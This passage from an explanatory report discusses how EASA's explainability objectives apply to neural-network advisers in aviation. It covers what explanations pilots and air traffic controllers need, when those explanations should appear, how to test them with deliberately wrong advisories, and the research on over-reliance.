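Without the images, the investigator could tell from the recorded corners and positions when the estimate went wrong, how quickly, and whether a monitor reacted, but not whether the cause was a hangar, glare or a dirty lens. The risk of missing inputs is smaller for the conflict adviser, because radar tracks, flight plans and winds take little space. Its recorder can keep every input, along with the scores of the solutions that the network ranked lower.

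Investigators also can't tell from replaying the network what the pilot saw or understood. For that, they need the display state, the warnings and the pilot's actions on the same time base as the images. To find out why the network learned to rely on a hangar, they need the training data. The applicant should keep this data, together with the frozen network and the software to run it, for as long as the system is in service. EASA's means of compliance for EXP-09 require tools to convert the recorded data into readable form, but don't explicitly require a working copy of the network.

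## What an explanation for pilots and controllers should contain

Unlike an investigator, a controller has to accept or reject a proposed turn from what is on the screen. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-14, which apply from Level 1B upwards, cover what the system should show there. Under the central one, EXP-12, the recipient should be able to use the explanation to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate.

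### Existing rules for cockpits and control rooms

Applicants with a cockpit system can build on CS 25.1302, the certification specification on human factors in the flight decks of large aeroplanes. It is meant to prevent crew errors caused by the design and to help crews manage those that still occur. It already requires information for the crew to be clear and unambiguous, and equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene. EASA has the same requirement for helicopters and considers it a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. The applicant for a diversion adviser could therefore use the same simulator sessions to gather evidence on both the adviser's display and its explanations.

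However, EASA developed these rules for conventional automation, whose logic crews can learn. An applicant whose system uses a neural network must also meet the explainability objectives.

Air traffic control has no equivalent of CS 25.1302. The regulation that covers it, (EU) 2017/373, deals with fatigue, stress, rostering and psychoactive substances, but doesn't require anyone to consider human factors when designing equipment. A provider that changes its system must include people in the safety assessment, though not necessarily from a human-factors perspective. EASA instead refers applicants to two existing methods, the Human Performance Assessment Process from SESAR (the EU's research programme for air traffic management) and the human factors case from Eurocontrol (the European air traffic management organisation). The applicant for a conflict adviser will have to agree with the authority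 on many points that a cockpit applicant can take from established practice.

### Deciding which outputs need an explanation

Under EXP-10, the applicant should characterise the need for an explanation of each output that is relevant to the end user's tasks. EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance, but the applicant could start from the decision that each output supports. For the conflict adviser, the result might be:

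| Output | Controller's decision | What the controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | Whether the conflict is real | Which aircraft, when and how close |
| Proposed turn | Whether to accept, change or reject it | Its effect on every aircraft nearby |
| Ranking of solutions | Whether to prefer another solution | What the second choice would gain or cost |
| No alert | Whether to keep searching for conflicts | Training on which conflicts the adviser can miss |

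The last row is easy to forget, because nothing appears on the screen.

Outputs of the same type can also need different amounts of explanation. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, quotes a comparison with chess, where some moves need no explanation and others need a lot. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations were most valuable when controllers disagreed with the advice or had to document a decision. When controllers agreed, explanations were often unnecessary and could add to their workload. But users may also agree with an output when it is wrong, so an applicant shouldn't assume that an output needs no explanation just because users usually agree with it.

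### Making the explanation clear

EXP-11 requires explanations in a clear and unambiguous form. According to the anticipated means of compliance, end users should perceive an explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task and find that it helps them act. An applicant can test the first two points by asking controllers to say in their own words what a display means.

A display from the SESAR project ARTIMATION illustrates what such a test could uncover. The project resolves conflicts with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. A heatmap shows the paths the algorithm tried, in green if the aircraft stays more than 7 nautical miles from the others and in red if it comes closer.

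The usual minimum en route is 5 miles, so a controller could mistake a red path that is still legal for a loss of separation. Where green and red overlap, one aircraft can pass only if the other changes course far enough, so a controller who reads the overlap as simply safe or unsafe has misunderstood it. The designers can explain these rules in a briefing, but EXP-11 is about whether controllers still read the colours correctly with fifteen other aircraft on the screen.

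### Six things an explanation could include

For EXP-12, the anticipated means of compliance begins by repeating the objective, which doesn't help an applicant to decide when an explanation is relevant enough. EASA then lists six things that an explanation might include. For a diversion adviser that recommends an airport after a passenger falls ill, they could be:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
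| Goal | Reach a hospital as soon as possible with the fuel reserve intact |
| Training context | Trained on diversions of medium-sized jets, few of them at night |
| Usual way of reasoning | Medical facilities counted most, then flying time |
| Contextual elements | Fuel, weather, runway length and nearest hospital for each airport |
| Strategy | Eight more minutes in the air for a much shorter road journey |
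| Data sources | Airport weather report from 14:20; fuel from the aircraft's sensors |

EASA illustrates the last item with two pilots who get weather information from different sources. The values may differ, so the pilots need to know which source each used.

Some of the six items are harder to provide for a neural network than others. Conventional software can display the inputs and their sources, and the training context is the same on every flight. To describe the reasoning, the applicant needs an explanation method and has to show under EXP-17 that it is faithful.

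Whether the applicant can truthfully state the goal and the strategy depends on how the model learned. In the SESAR project MAHALO, Westin, Borst and colleagues built two kinds of conflict-resolution model, described in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. One used reinforcement learning with explicit aims, avoiding a loss of separation and deviating as little as possible from the flight path, which an applicant could show on the screen. The other was a neural network trained on controllers' solutions, so it learned whatever mixture of caution, convenience and habit lay behind them. If an applicant stated a goal for that network, it would be a guess about what the controllers were trying to achieve.

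### One advisory at three levels of detail

Suppose ALFA 12 is flying east and BRAVO 34 north, both at 35,000 feet and 480 knots. If neither changes course, they will pass 2.0 miles apart in eight minutes, but they must stay at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The adviser proposes that ALFA 12 turn ten degrees right and pass behind BRAVO 34, which would increase the passing distance to 9.9 miles.

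In about five minutes, the turn will also bring ALFA 12 within 3.0 miles of a westbound aircraft, CHARLIE 56. According to the system's data, this is safe because CHARLIE 56 is flying at 33,000 feet. But the controller has just cleared CHARLIE 56 by radio to climb to 35,000 feet, and the clearance isn't in the system yet. The advisory is therefore wrong, and only the controller has the information to notice the error.

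The system could display the advisory in three ways:

| Level | Text on the display | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short | ALFA 12: turn right 10 degrees. | Clear as an instruction, but fails EXP-12 because it gives no basis for judging the turn |
| Medium | ALFA 12: turn right 10 degrees. BRAVO 34: 9.9 miles (2.0 without turn). CHARLIE 56: 3.0 miles, staying at 33,000 feet. | Can meet EXP-11 and EXP-12, and suits a controller with a few minutes to decide (EXP-13) |
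| Detailed | The medium text, plus: Goal: keep all aircraft 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart, then shortest route. Ranking: distance from BRAVO 34 60%, added route 25%, number of instructions 15%. Second choice: turn left 10 degrees, 5.9 miles from BRAVO 34. Data: radar 12:04, winds 06:00, levels from entered clearances. Training: recorded and simulated traffic, few cases with more than 20 aircraft. | Has the content for EXP-12, but is likely to fail EXP-11 and EXP-13 in a busy sector; better for training |

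With the medium text, the controller can see that the proposal assumes CHARLIE 56 will stay at 33,000 feet, and can reject the proposal. The detailed text includes the same assumption, but its 80 or so words take around twenty seconds to read, compared with five for the medium text. It also gives the alternative the controller now needs, a left turn that would keep ALFA 12 about 17 miles from CHARLIE 56. A sensible design might add that alternative to the medium text and leave out the percentages, which the controller cannot check.

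The medium text explains almost nothing about the network. Conventional software can calculate the predicted distances from positions and speeds, whichever model proposed the turn. But the test under EXP-12 is whether the controller can judge the decision, and the distances are more useful for that than an account of how the network ranked the solutions. An assessor could still object that EASA defines explainability as information on how an application produces its results, so the applicant should find out early whether the authority accepts this reading of EXP-12.

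The example also indicates that, of EASA's six contents, contextual elements and data sources matter most here, ahead of the reasoning. If the climb clearance had been in the system, conventional software could have blocked the turn before it reached the controller. The errors left for the controller to catch come mainly from information the system lacks. To catch them, the controller has to see what the system assumed and compare it with what he or she knows.

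### Why an engineer's saliency map doesn't help the controller

The MAHALO network received each conflict as a 128-by-64-pixel picture showing the safe and unsafe headings and speeds for an aircraft. An engineer could make a saliency map of such a picture. If the map's brightest pixels were in an empty corner of the picture, the engineer would suspect that the network had learned something irrelevant.

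If the conflict adviser used a similar network, a saliency map for ALFA 12's turn would probably highlight the region that BRAVO 34 blocks. The map could be faithful and still be useless to the controller. It would look the same whether CHARLIE 56 stayed level or climbed, because the network had no data on the climb. Even a bright patch at CHARLIE 56 could mean either that CHARLIE 56 counted against the turn or that the network detected enough room around it.

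The map fails EXP-12 because the controller can't use it to tell an appropriate turn from an inappropriate one. An applicant can test any proposed explanation the same way, by producing it for a correct advisory and for a similar incorrect one. If the two explanations look alike to a controller, the explanation isn't relevant to the decision, however well it describes the network.

### Choosing and customising the level of detail

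Under EXP-13, the applicant defines how much detail an explanation contains, taking into account the task, the situation, the end user's expertise and the general trust in the system. EASA expects novices to need more detail than experienced users, and everyone to need concise explanations when time is short. It acknowledges that too little detail can leave users without understanding, while too much takes effort to process.

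Users' trust in a system is a doubtful basis for deciding how much detail an explanation should contain. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept fewer details, while those who don't may want more. But a controller who trusts the adviser too much is most likely to accept the turn towards CHARLIE 56, and reducing the detail would remove the clue to the error. The applicant should base the minimum content on the errors a user has to catch, and use trust only to decide what to add.

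The SESAR project TAPAS tested detailed explanations on flow managers, who adjust the next day's traffic so that sectors don't exceed their capacity. As Valle, Lema and colleagues describe in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, a deep reinforcement-learning model assigned delays to flights, and a decision tree trained to imitate it supplied arguments for each delay and for the alternative. Operational staff from the Spanish provider ENAIRE used the tools for three days, the first for training.

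The participants found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access. They said they wouldn't consult the step-by-step account of the calculation during operations, though it would probably be useful for certification and training. They also wanted the effects in the units they use to make their own decisions, by sector rather than by flight and with totals such as the delay saved.

For conflict resolution, the TAPAS team's display listed the aircraft involved, the time and place of closest approach, the severity of the conflict and the possible instructions, ranked by how likely they were to solve it. The team didn't try to explain the model's reasoning. Their display is close to the medium text for ALFA 12.

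EXP-14, on customisation, applies only where the system offers it. EASA says the designer can set a default level of detail, users can choose one in advance, or the system can adapt it to the situation within limits set by the design. The TAPAS conflict table let controllers hide any column, but a controller who hid the altitudes would lose the information needed to reject ALFA 12's turn. An applicant should therefore define a minimum set of information that no setting can remove, and test EXP-12 with only that information on the screen.

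### What the user experiments measured

An applicant may want to support its choice of content with user experiments. These can measure whether people like an explanation, understand it, accept the AI's advice or make better decisions, but a good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on the others.

The ARTIMATION experiment mostly measured participants' workload and how much they liked the displays. Cartocci and colleagues analysed data from 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students close to finishing their training. Each person saw proposed solutions with the heatmap and, separately, on a "black box" display that showed only the new paths, the instructions and the minimum distance. For each display, the researchers analysed one scenario after a warm-up.

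Participants were more willing to use the system with the heatmap, though only just significantly (*p* = 0.048). They didn't expect the heatmap to improve their work more than the plain display would (*p* = 0.62). A brain-activity measure of workload was lower with the heatmap (*p* = 0.034), but the choice of display accounted for less than 2 per cent of the total variation. Lower workload could mean that the solution was easier to check, or that people checked it less. The researchers suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they didn't record errors or decision times.

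The heatmap did less well in the interviews. Experts ultimately preferred the plain display and worried that the heatmap would clutter the radar picture and hide critical information. Students were open to both. This difference partly supports EASA's view that experienced users need less detail, although the experts also said they would need more explainability before they could trust the system.

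MAHALO came closer to measuring understanding and acceptance. Westin and colleagues first had 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden solve 36 short conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, the controllers each responded to 18 advisories, and data from 32 controllers were usable. The advice matched the controller's own habits, those of the group, or the solution that the reinforcement-learning model rated best. The display showed the new heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a short text that included the intended distance between the aircraft.

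The level of detail had no significant main effect on any measure. For understanding, this may be because the controllers already understood the advice without more detail. In one Swedish scenario, the middle half of the controllers rated their understanding of the personal and the optimised advice between 5 and 6 out of 6 when they saw only the heading. A simple conflict between two aircraft is probably too easy a case to show what an explanation can contribute.

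In one Italian scenario with the full text, the half of the controllers whose usual separation was closer to the optimised advice's target left the planned distance unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. The text seems to have helped the second group see that the advice differed from their usual practice. Westin and colleagues conclude that better understanding doesn't necessarily increase acceptance, and that designers should aim for informed decisions instead.

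Neither acceptance nor agreement shows that the controllers decided well. None of the three kinds of advice was deliberately unsafe, and in Italy the controllers could change an advisory but not reject it. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another paper from the project, has a table that classifies AI by what it does and whether the controller understands why. An AI that does "the right thing" for reasons the controller understands is "perfect", and one that does "a strange thing" for understandable reasons is "peculiar". But in this table, "right" means matching the controller's own strategy. If the controller would also have turned ALFA 12 towards CHARLIE 56, advice to do so would count as right and would reinforce the mistake.

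There is less evidence on pilots. Ternus (2024) held a workshop with experts to develop a concept for an assistant that monitors the route and destination and suggests alternate airports. Such work helps an applicant decide what to show, but it doesn't establish whether crews choose better airports with the assistant. Zhang, Feger and colleagues came closer in a 2024 study with 32 professional pilots, which compared diversion recommendations with continuous support for assessing the situation. Pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of support, and continuous support helped them think beyond the limits of the system. Many of their comments favoured quick access to information over recommendations.

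### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation may persuade people to follow advice without helping them to judge it. In a 2021 study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, people classified reviews and answered logic questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and their results were no better than when they saw only a confidence value.

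Newer studies suggest the problem remains. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made participants rely more on its answers, both correct and incorrect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that explanations did not significantly affect their joint performance.

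Defenders of explanations can reply that an explanation's effect depends on what it contains. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, some of whom solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a difficult answer much easier to check. A highlighted path through a maze is easy to verify, as are the predicted positions of three aircraft, but the 60, 25 and 15 per cent in the detailed text are not. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave its sources, which gives some support for including data sources in an explanation.

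Controllers and pilots are trained professionals, unlike most participants in these experiments, but expertise is not a reliable safeguard. MAHALO offers some evidence that it helps, since controllers who disagreed with the advice tended to change it more when they had more detail. But in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, pilots with an inaccurate aid did worse than pilots with no aid.

Designers can also make people think before they see or accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 participants, for example by asking them to make their own decision first. This reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An applicant who chooses a display by user satisfaction could therefore reject the one that best prevents over-reliance. The extra step also takes time that a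 controller may not have.

EASA cautions that explainability is only one contributor to trust, and that its effect on trust depends on the context, the situation, and the user's experience and training. According to a note on one of Waller's slides, EASA is moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to human factors. Over-reliance fits better there because human-factors specialists can measure it in a simulator.

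### Testing EXP-12 with wrong advisories

To test whether an explanation meets EXP-12, an assessor can give controllers a mixture of correct and wrong advisories and count how many of each they reject. Suppose that twenty controllers judge 30 advisories with each of three displays, and that six of the 30 are wrong. For each display, this gives 120 judgments of wrong advisories and 480 of correct ones. The results might be:

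| Display | Wrong advisories rejected | Correct advisories rejected | Advisories accepted overall | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 72 of 120 | 48 of 480 | 80% | 84% |
| Explanation A | 48 of 120 | 24 of 480 | 88% | 84% |
| Explanation B | 102 of 120 | 48 of 480 | 75% | 89% |

An applicant who measured only acceptance would choose Explanation A, which has the highest. But controllers who see it accept 72 wrong advisories, compared with 48 without an explanation. The share of right decisions does not reveal this, because these controllers also reject fewer correct advisories. Explanation B has the lowest acceptance but is the only one that helps controllers judge the advice.

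The assessor should include realistic errors, such as a missing clearance, an outdated wind forecast or a military area that has just reopened. For a diversion adviser, the recommended airport could have closed its runway after the last data update. The system itself must generate the explanations from the faulty data, because explanations written by the experimenters may include hints that the real system could never give.

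Controllers should also say why they rejected an advisory. In an earlier SESAR project, MUFASA, controllers sometimes rejected replays of their own solutions when they mistakenly believed that these came from automation. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, uses simulations with 14 controllers to investigate three possible factors in such rejections, including bias about the source of the advice. A controller who rejects ALFA 12's turn out of general dislike of automation has made the right decision, but not because of the explanation. The assessor should count a rejection as evidence for EXP-12 only if the controller identifies the fault.

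EASA sets no pass mark, so the applicant and the authority should agree on one before the trial. At a minimum, controllers should reject clearly more wrong advisories with the explanation than without it, without rejecting many more correct ones. If they reject 102 of 120 wrong advisories, the rate is 85 per cent, with a margin of error of about six points if the judgments are independent. Because each controller makes six of the judgments, they aren't fully independent, so the assessor should also check whether a few controllers account for most of the misses.

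The test will still overestimate how well controllers catch errors in service. When one advisory in five is wrong, people soon learn to look for mistakes, but in a real control room they might see hundreds of correct advisories before a wrong one. The assessor can add a session in which each controller meets a single wrong advisory after an hour or more of correct ones. This is more realistic but gives only one result per person. If 18 of 20 controllers reject the wrong advisory, the true rejection rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent.

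## When pilots and controllers should get the information

The controller who should reject ALFA 12's turn needs to see what the adviser assumed about CHARLIE 56 before the pilot starts turning. Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when explanations will be available, taking into account how time-critical the situation is, what the end user needs and the operational impact. Under EXP-16, end users should be able to get an explanation, or more detail, on request. EXP-18 covers training and procedures for what the monitors report, and EXP-19 covers timely information on unsafe operating conditions. EASA gives one anticipated means of compliance for EXP-15 and EXP-16 together, and none for EXP-18 or EXP-19.

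### EASA's time scheme

EASA separates the time before an operation from the time during it. It then divides the second period into before, during and after a decision or action by the system:

| When | What the end user gets | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | Training on how the system works, and information on how the airline or operator has customised it | End users can later interpret the system's behaviour themselves |
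| Before a decision or action | Notice of anything that affects the conduct of the operation | End users can prepare or object, and avoid being startled |
| During it | Information on strategic and tactical decisions | End users can follow the steps the system is taking |
| After it | An explanation that came too late to use, that somebody requested, or that the design provides afterwards | End users can update their picture of the situation and build trust |

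EASA's example for the second row is a system that can lower the undercarriage, which changes the aircraft's performance, mainly by adding drag, so the crew should know beforehand. EASA says the information is for the crew's "acknowledgement or not", which doesn't specify what the system should do if nobody answers. The undercarriage may come down late if the system waits for consent while both pilots are busy, but the crew may get drag it didn't want if the system goes ahead after a few seconds. The applicant has to choose one of these behaviours and teach it to crews.

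EASA adds that the more short-term and tactical the information is, the more it should come before the action. The system can explain a fuel-saving route while the aircraft is flying it, since the crew can still easily change course. But if the controller learned the reasons for ALFA 12's turn only once the aircraft was turning, rejecting the turn would take a second instruction.

EASA lets applicants give explanations after the event for "any justified reason", which hardly limits them. An authority could ask what the end user would have done with the same information a minute earlier. If the user would have rejected the AI's proposal, the explanation comes too late.

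In *Look Who's Talking Now*, a driving-simulator study with 32 participants, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) compared explanations given before and after an automated car acted. People trusted the car more, and preferred it, when it explained its actions beforehand. Their anxiety and workload didn't differ. This supports EASA's preference for early information, but only for trust, and the participants were not professionals supervising a system.

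A system can show its next steps only if it has planned them. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents handle simulated traffic. Hawk, a rule-based agent, plans no further than its next clearance, so the controllers had to infer what it would do next from its past clearances. Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together and displays them in advance. The controllers saw the benefit of this, but one also found it "a lot to interpret". The findings are preliminary and neither agent is a neural network. Still, a network that ranks one manoeuvre at a time has the same limitation as Hawk, so its applicant can't provide a longer plan.

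*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026) proposes presenting an agent's plans as flight strips, a format controllers already know. An assessor could then count how often the agent follows the plans it presented.

### A time budget

An applicant can estimate how much text fits into a situation with a simple subtraction:

reading time = time until it is too late − time to decide − time to act

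Brysbaert (2019) reviewed 190 studies in *How Many Words Do We Read Per Minute?* and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, or about 40 words in ten seconds. This is an upper limit for a cockpit or control room, because the readers in those studies had nothing else to do.

The last chance to act usually comes before the dangerous moment. If ALFA 12 turns ten degrees at once, it will pass 9.9 miles from BRAVO 34, but each minute of delay reduces that distance by about a mile. After five minutes, the same turn no longer gives the required 5 miles, although the closest approach is still three minutes away.

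The times in this table are illustrative, apart from the five seconds for collision avoidance and the five minutes for ALFA 12:

| Situation | Until too late | To decide | To act | Left for reading | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion to another airport | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1,200 |
| Proposed turn for ALFA 12 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 minutes | 960 |
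| Short-term conflict alert | 40 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 10 seconds | 40 |
| Collision-avoidance advisory | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | None | 0 |

Pilots will not read 1,200 words about a diversion, but they have time to compare airports, ask for details and check each other's conclusions.

The controller can't spend all four minutes on ALFA 12, because there are other aircraft to handle. An even split among fifteen aircraft leaves 16 seconds for each, or 64 words. The medium-length advisory fits easily, but the detailed one doesn't.

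A short-term conflict alert is a conventional safety net for the controller. It warns of a potential or actual infringement of the separation minimum, according to SKYbrary's *EUROCONTROL STCA Specification and Guidance Material* (2022). The table assumes that the alert comes 90 seconds before the closest approach and that the aircraft needs 50 seconds to respond and move clear. The remaining reading time is enough for the two callsigns, the predicted distance and perhaps one other aircraft to avoid.

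### When there is no time to explain

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) works on board the aircraft, independently of air traffic control. According to *ACAS Safety Letter NOV* (2022), it first gives a traffic advisory, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the risk persists, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed. The FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) states that the system relies on a prompt response. The pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, and should respond within two and a half seconds if the advisory is later strengthened or reversed.

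TCAS fits EASA's description of a time-critical situation, in which a real-time explanation has "no need or benefit" for the end user. The Flight Safety Foundation cites official advice that a delayed response can eliminate TCAS's protection altogether. A pilot who stops to read why TCAS has instructed a climb could lose that protection.

However, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings from core European airspace and found that crews often don't fly resolution advisories correctly. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) reports that failure to follow these advisories is among Europe's top five operational safety hazards. Radar shows what the aircraft did but not why, so these findings don't establish that pilots doubted the advice or that an explanation would have helped.

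TCAS prepares the crew with a traffic advisory, which usually comes 10 to 15 seconds before the resolution advisory. But advance information can also tempt people to act too soon, so the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016) reminds pilots that they must not manoeuvre on the basis of the traffic display alone. An applicant who gives end users early notice should also say clearly what they may do with it.

The 2002 collision near Überlingen in southern Germany, which killed 71 people, shows what happens when training and rules haven't settled which instruction pilots should follow. According to the German investigators, the controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb. They kept descending, and so did the other aircraft, whose crew was following its own TCAS. The investigators found the rules on TCAS incomplete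 and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew had no time to work out which instruction was better, so they needed to know before the flight which one took precedence. Today, pilots must promptly follow a TCAS resolution advisory, which authorises them to depart from the controller's clearance.

### More detail on request

Under EXP-16, the applicant can keep the first display short. For ALFA 12, the controller could see the medium-length text first and touch the callsign to get the second-choice solution. Requesting more detail takes time, though, so the first display has to include anything the controller needs to reject a wrong proposal.

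The system should also explain each proposal using the data it was based on. If the adviser makes a proposal at 12:04 and the controller asks about it at 12:06, an explanation based on the newer radar data may describe a proposal the adviser would no longer make. The system has to keep the original inputs and show which of them have changed since, because the change may be what the controller most needs to know.

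The applicant can also learn from what controllers request. If controllers open the altitude details on most proposals, those details belong on the first display. If nobody opens a page in months of operation, it may be useless or too hard to reach, and the applicant would have to ask controllers which is the case.

### Surprise, time pressure and false alarms

Pilots can perform a practised response much less well when the event surprises them. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) had 18 airline pilots deal with stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded quickly and consistently when the events came as they do in training, but their responses were slower and varied much more when the same events came unexpectedly. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found that 20 airline pilots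 also followed the stall-recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them.

Both experiments support EASA's concern about startle. They also suggest that an applicant can't rely on a handover procedure that end users have practised only when told in advance that a handover was coming.

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a 2007 study by Mosier, Sethi and colleagues, found that professional pilots under time pressure searched for less information and diagnosed problems less accurately. Contradictory information made this worse. An explanation that presents reasons for and against a proposal may therefore suit a diversion but not a conflict alert.

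The closest evidence on warning time comes from drivers. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) asked people in a driving simulator to take over from the automation either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers decided faster but generally responded less well. A fast response is therefore weak evidence that a warning came early enough, so a simulator trial should measure what people did as well as how quickly they did it.

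Frequent false alarms can make people ignore true ones. In a laboratory study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If pilots did the same with the runway monitor in the earlier example, where 4.5 per cent of alarms were true, they would ignore almost all of its alarms.

Controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 real conflict alerts at American control centres, of which 45 per cent were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no sign that controllers ignored the true ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert, which they could do because they could see the traffic themselves. A pilot who gets an alarm about the contrast distribution of a camera image cannot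 see the problem independently, so the result may not apply there.

### Handing over when the model leaves its ODD

A handover is the main test of EXP-19, because end users have to act in time without the system they were using. Suppose a version of the landing aid steers the aircraft through the autopilot. At 90 knots on a three-degree glide path, the aircraft descends about 8 feet per second. If the camera image leaves the ODD at 300 feet, and the pilot has to take over or go around by 200, the pilot has about 12 seconds. If deciding takes five seconds and acting takes five, two are left for reading, which is enough for eight words. The message "Guidance lost. Fly manually or go around" fits, but there is no room to add the reason for the loss.

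At 600 feet, the same calculation leaves 40 seconds for reading. How early the system can warn depends on the limit that the aircraft is about to cross:

- The system can predict the end of daylight from the clock and the planned arrival time, so it can warn the pilot before take-off.
- Weather reports may show falling visibility half an hour ahead.
- A gust can push the roll angle past its limit within a second, leaving no time for advance notice.

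Earlier warnings are also more often wrong, because the weather may improve. The applicant can therefore use a quiet message when the flight may reach a limit and an alert when it has crossed one. The quiet message reduces surprise without requiring the pilot to act yet.

For Level 2 systems, EASA has separate objectives on failures. The system should diagnose a failure, propose a solution and help the end user carry it out. Under the anticipated means of compliance, it should also explain what went wrong, why it happened, how it affects the output and when the system will work again. EASA doesn't specify an order for presenting this information. If the pilot has only two seconds to read, the system should first display what it has stopped doing and what the pilot has to do now, and leave the cause until the aircraft is safe.

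The end user has less time to respond at Level 3A, where they don't supervise constantly. EASA's example is a person on the ground who manages several unmanned aircraft. That person first has to recognise which aircraft needs help and what it was doing. If this takes 20 seconds, the 12-second handover is impossible, and the system needs a safe action it can carry out alone.

To meet EXP-18 for the conflict adviser, the applicant could start with these procedures:

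| Monitor result | Display | Controller's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence below the limit | The conflict without a proposed solution | Solve the conflict unaided |
| Traffic density outside the ODD | Adviser unavailable in this sector | Work without it and tell the supervisor |
| Wind forecast too old | Proposals withdrawn | Check predicted distances by other means until the update |
| Monitor failed | Adviser off | Don't use earlier proposals |

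Controllers also need to learn that the absence of a warning doesn't guarantee that the input is good, because a monitor can miss some bad inputs.

An air traffic control applicant can base the form of these procedures on EUROCONTROL's guidelines for short-term conflict alerts, which already cover training and competence, local instructions, the controller's actions and the analysis of how the alert performs. But the procedures need to teach a different response. A safety net alert calls for action, whereas a low-confidence message mostly means that the controller should stop relying on the adviser.

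In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says that having a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerting, and the ability to override and recover. A timely warning therefore meets only part of the need. A controller who loses the adviser in a busy sector must still be able to resolve conflicts without it, and may be out of practice if the adviser usually does this.

### Whether the explanation is ready in time

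Computing an explanation uses up part of the time budget before anyone can read it. Suppose that the landing aid's network takes 20 milliseconds per run on the aircraft's hardware, and that a small conflict network with twenty named inputs takes 0.1 milliseconds. If the runs follow one after another, the computing times would be roughly:

| Method | Landing aid | Conflict adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.06 seconds | Under a millisecond |
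| Occlusion, 961 runs | 19 seconds | Not suited to named inputs |
| LIME, 1,000 runs | 20 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Shapley values from 2,000 combinations, 100 runs each | Over an hour | 20 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values for 20 inputs, 100 runs each | Not applicable | Almost 3 hours |

On an image network, LIME would take longer than the whole handover at 300 feet, but for the small network it would be fast enough even for a conflict alert. The runs are independent, so parallel hardware could shorten all these times if the applicant can get it approved.

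Formal explanations are still too slow for any of these situations except perhaps a diversion. Even for small taxiing networks, VeriX's average times ranged from about two minutes to two and a half hours. For operational use, an applicant needs an upper limit rather than an average, because it has to promise when the explanation will be on the screen. LIME's limit is predictable because it uses a fixed number of runs, but the time for an exact proof can grow enormously on some inputs.

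The adviser can hide much of the delay by computing an explanation before it displays the proposal. With ALFA 12, waiting 20 seconds would use up about a third of a mile of the 9.9 miles, which is acceptable. The adviser could also prepare explanations of its three best solutions in the background, so that they are ready when the controller asks. The adviser's training context and general limits don't change between flights, so engineers can describe them once.

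However, prepared explanations can go out of date. If CHARLIE 56 starts to climb between the calculation and the display, the system must recompute the explanation or withdraw it together with the proposal. Showing the old explanation would be worse than showing nothing, because the controller would read that CHARLIE 56 is staying level.

Computing time matters less if the explanation consists of quantities the system already has, such as the distances in the medium-length advisory or the runway corners on the landing aid's inset. An applicant whose users have only seconds should look for such quantities before trying to speed up a saliency method.

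### What training can teach about a neural network

When end users have no time to read anything, they recall what they learned in training and "compute their own explanation" of what the system is doing, which EASA calls latent explainability. Developers can state the rules of conventional automation in its manual, but they can't do this for a neural network because they don't know its rules themselves.

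Knowing the rules behind a system's advice may be less important than it seems. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) names two kinds of collision-avoidance system that Europe mandates, TCAS II and the newer ACAS X variants. People wrote the logic of TCAS II, whereas ACAS X selects its advisories from a large table that a computer optimised by weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. Pilots nevertheless use much the same displays and procedures for both. But a controller needs to understand more about their system than a pilot does, because the controller has to decide whether to accept a turn it proposes, while the pilot has to follow a resolution advisory.

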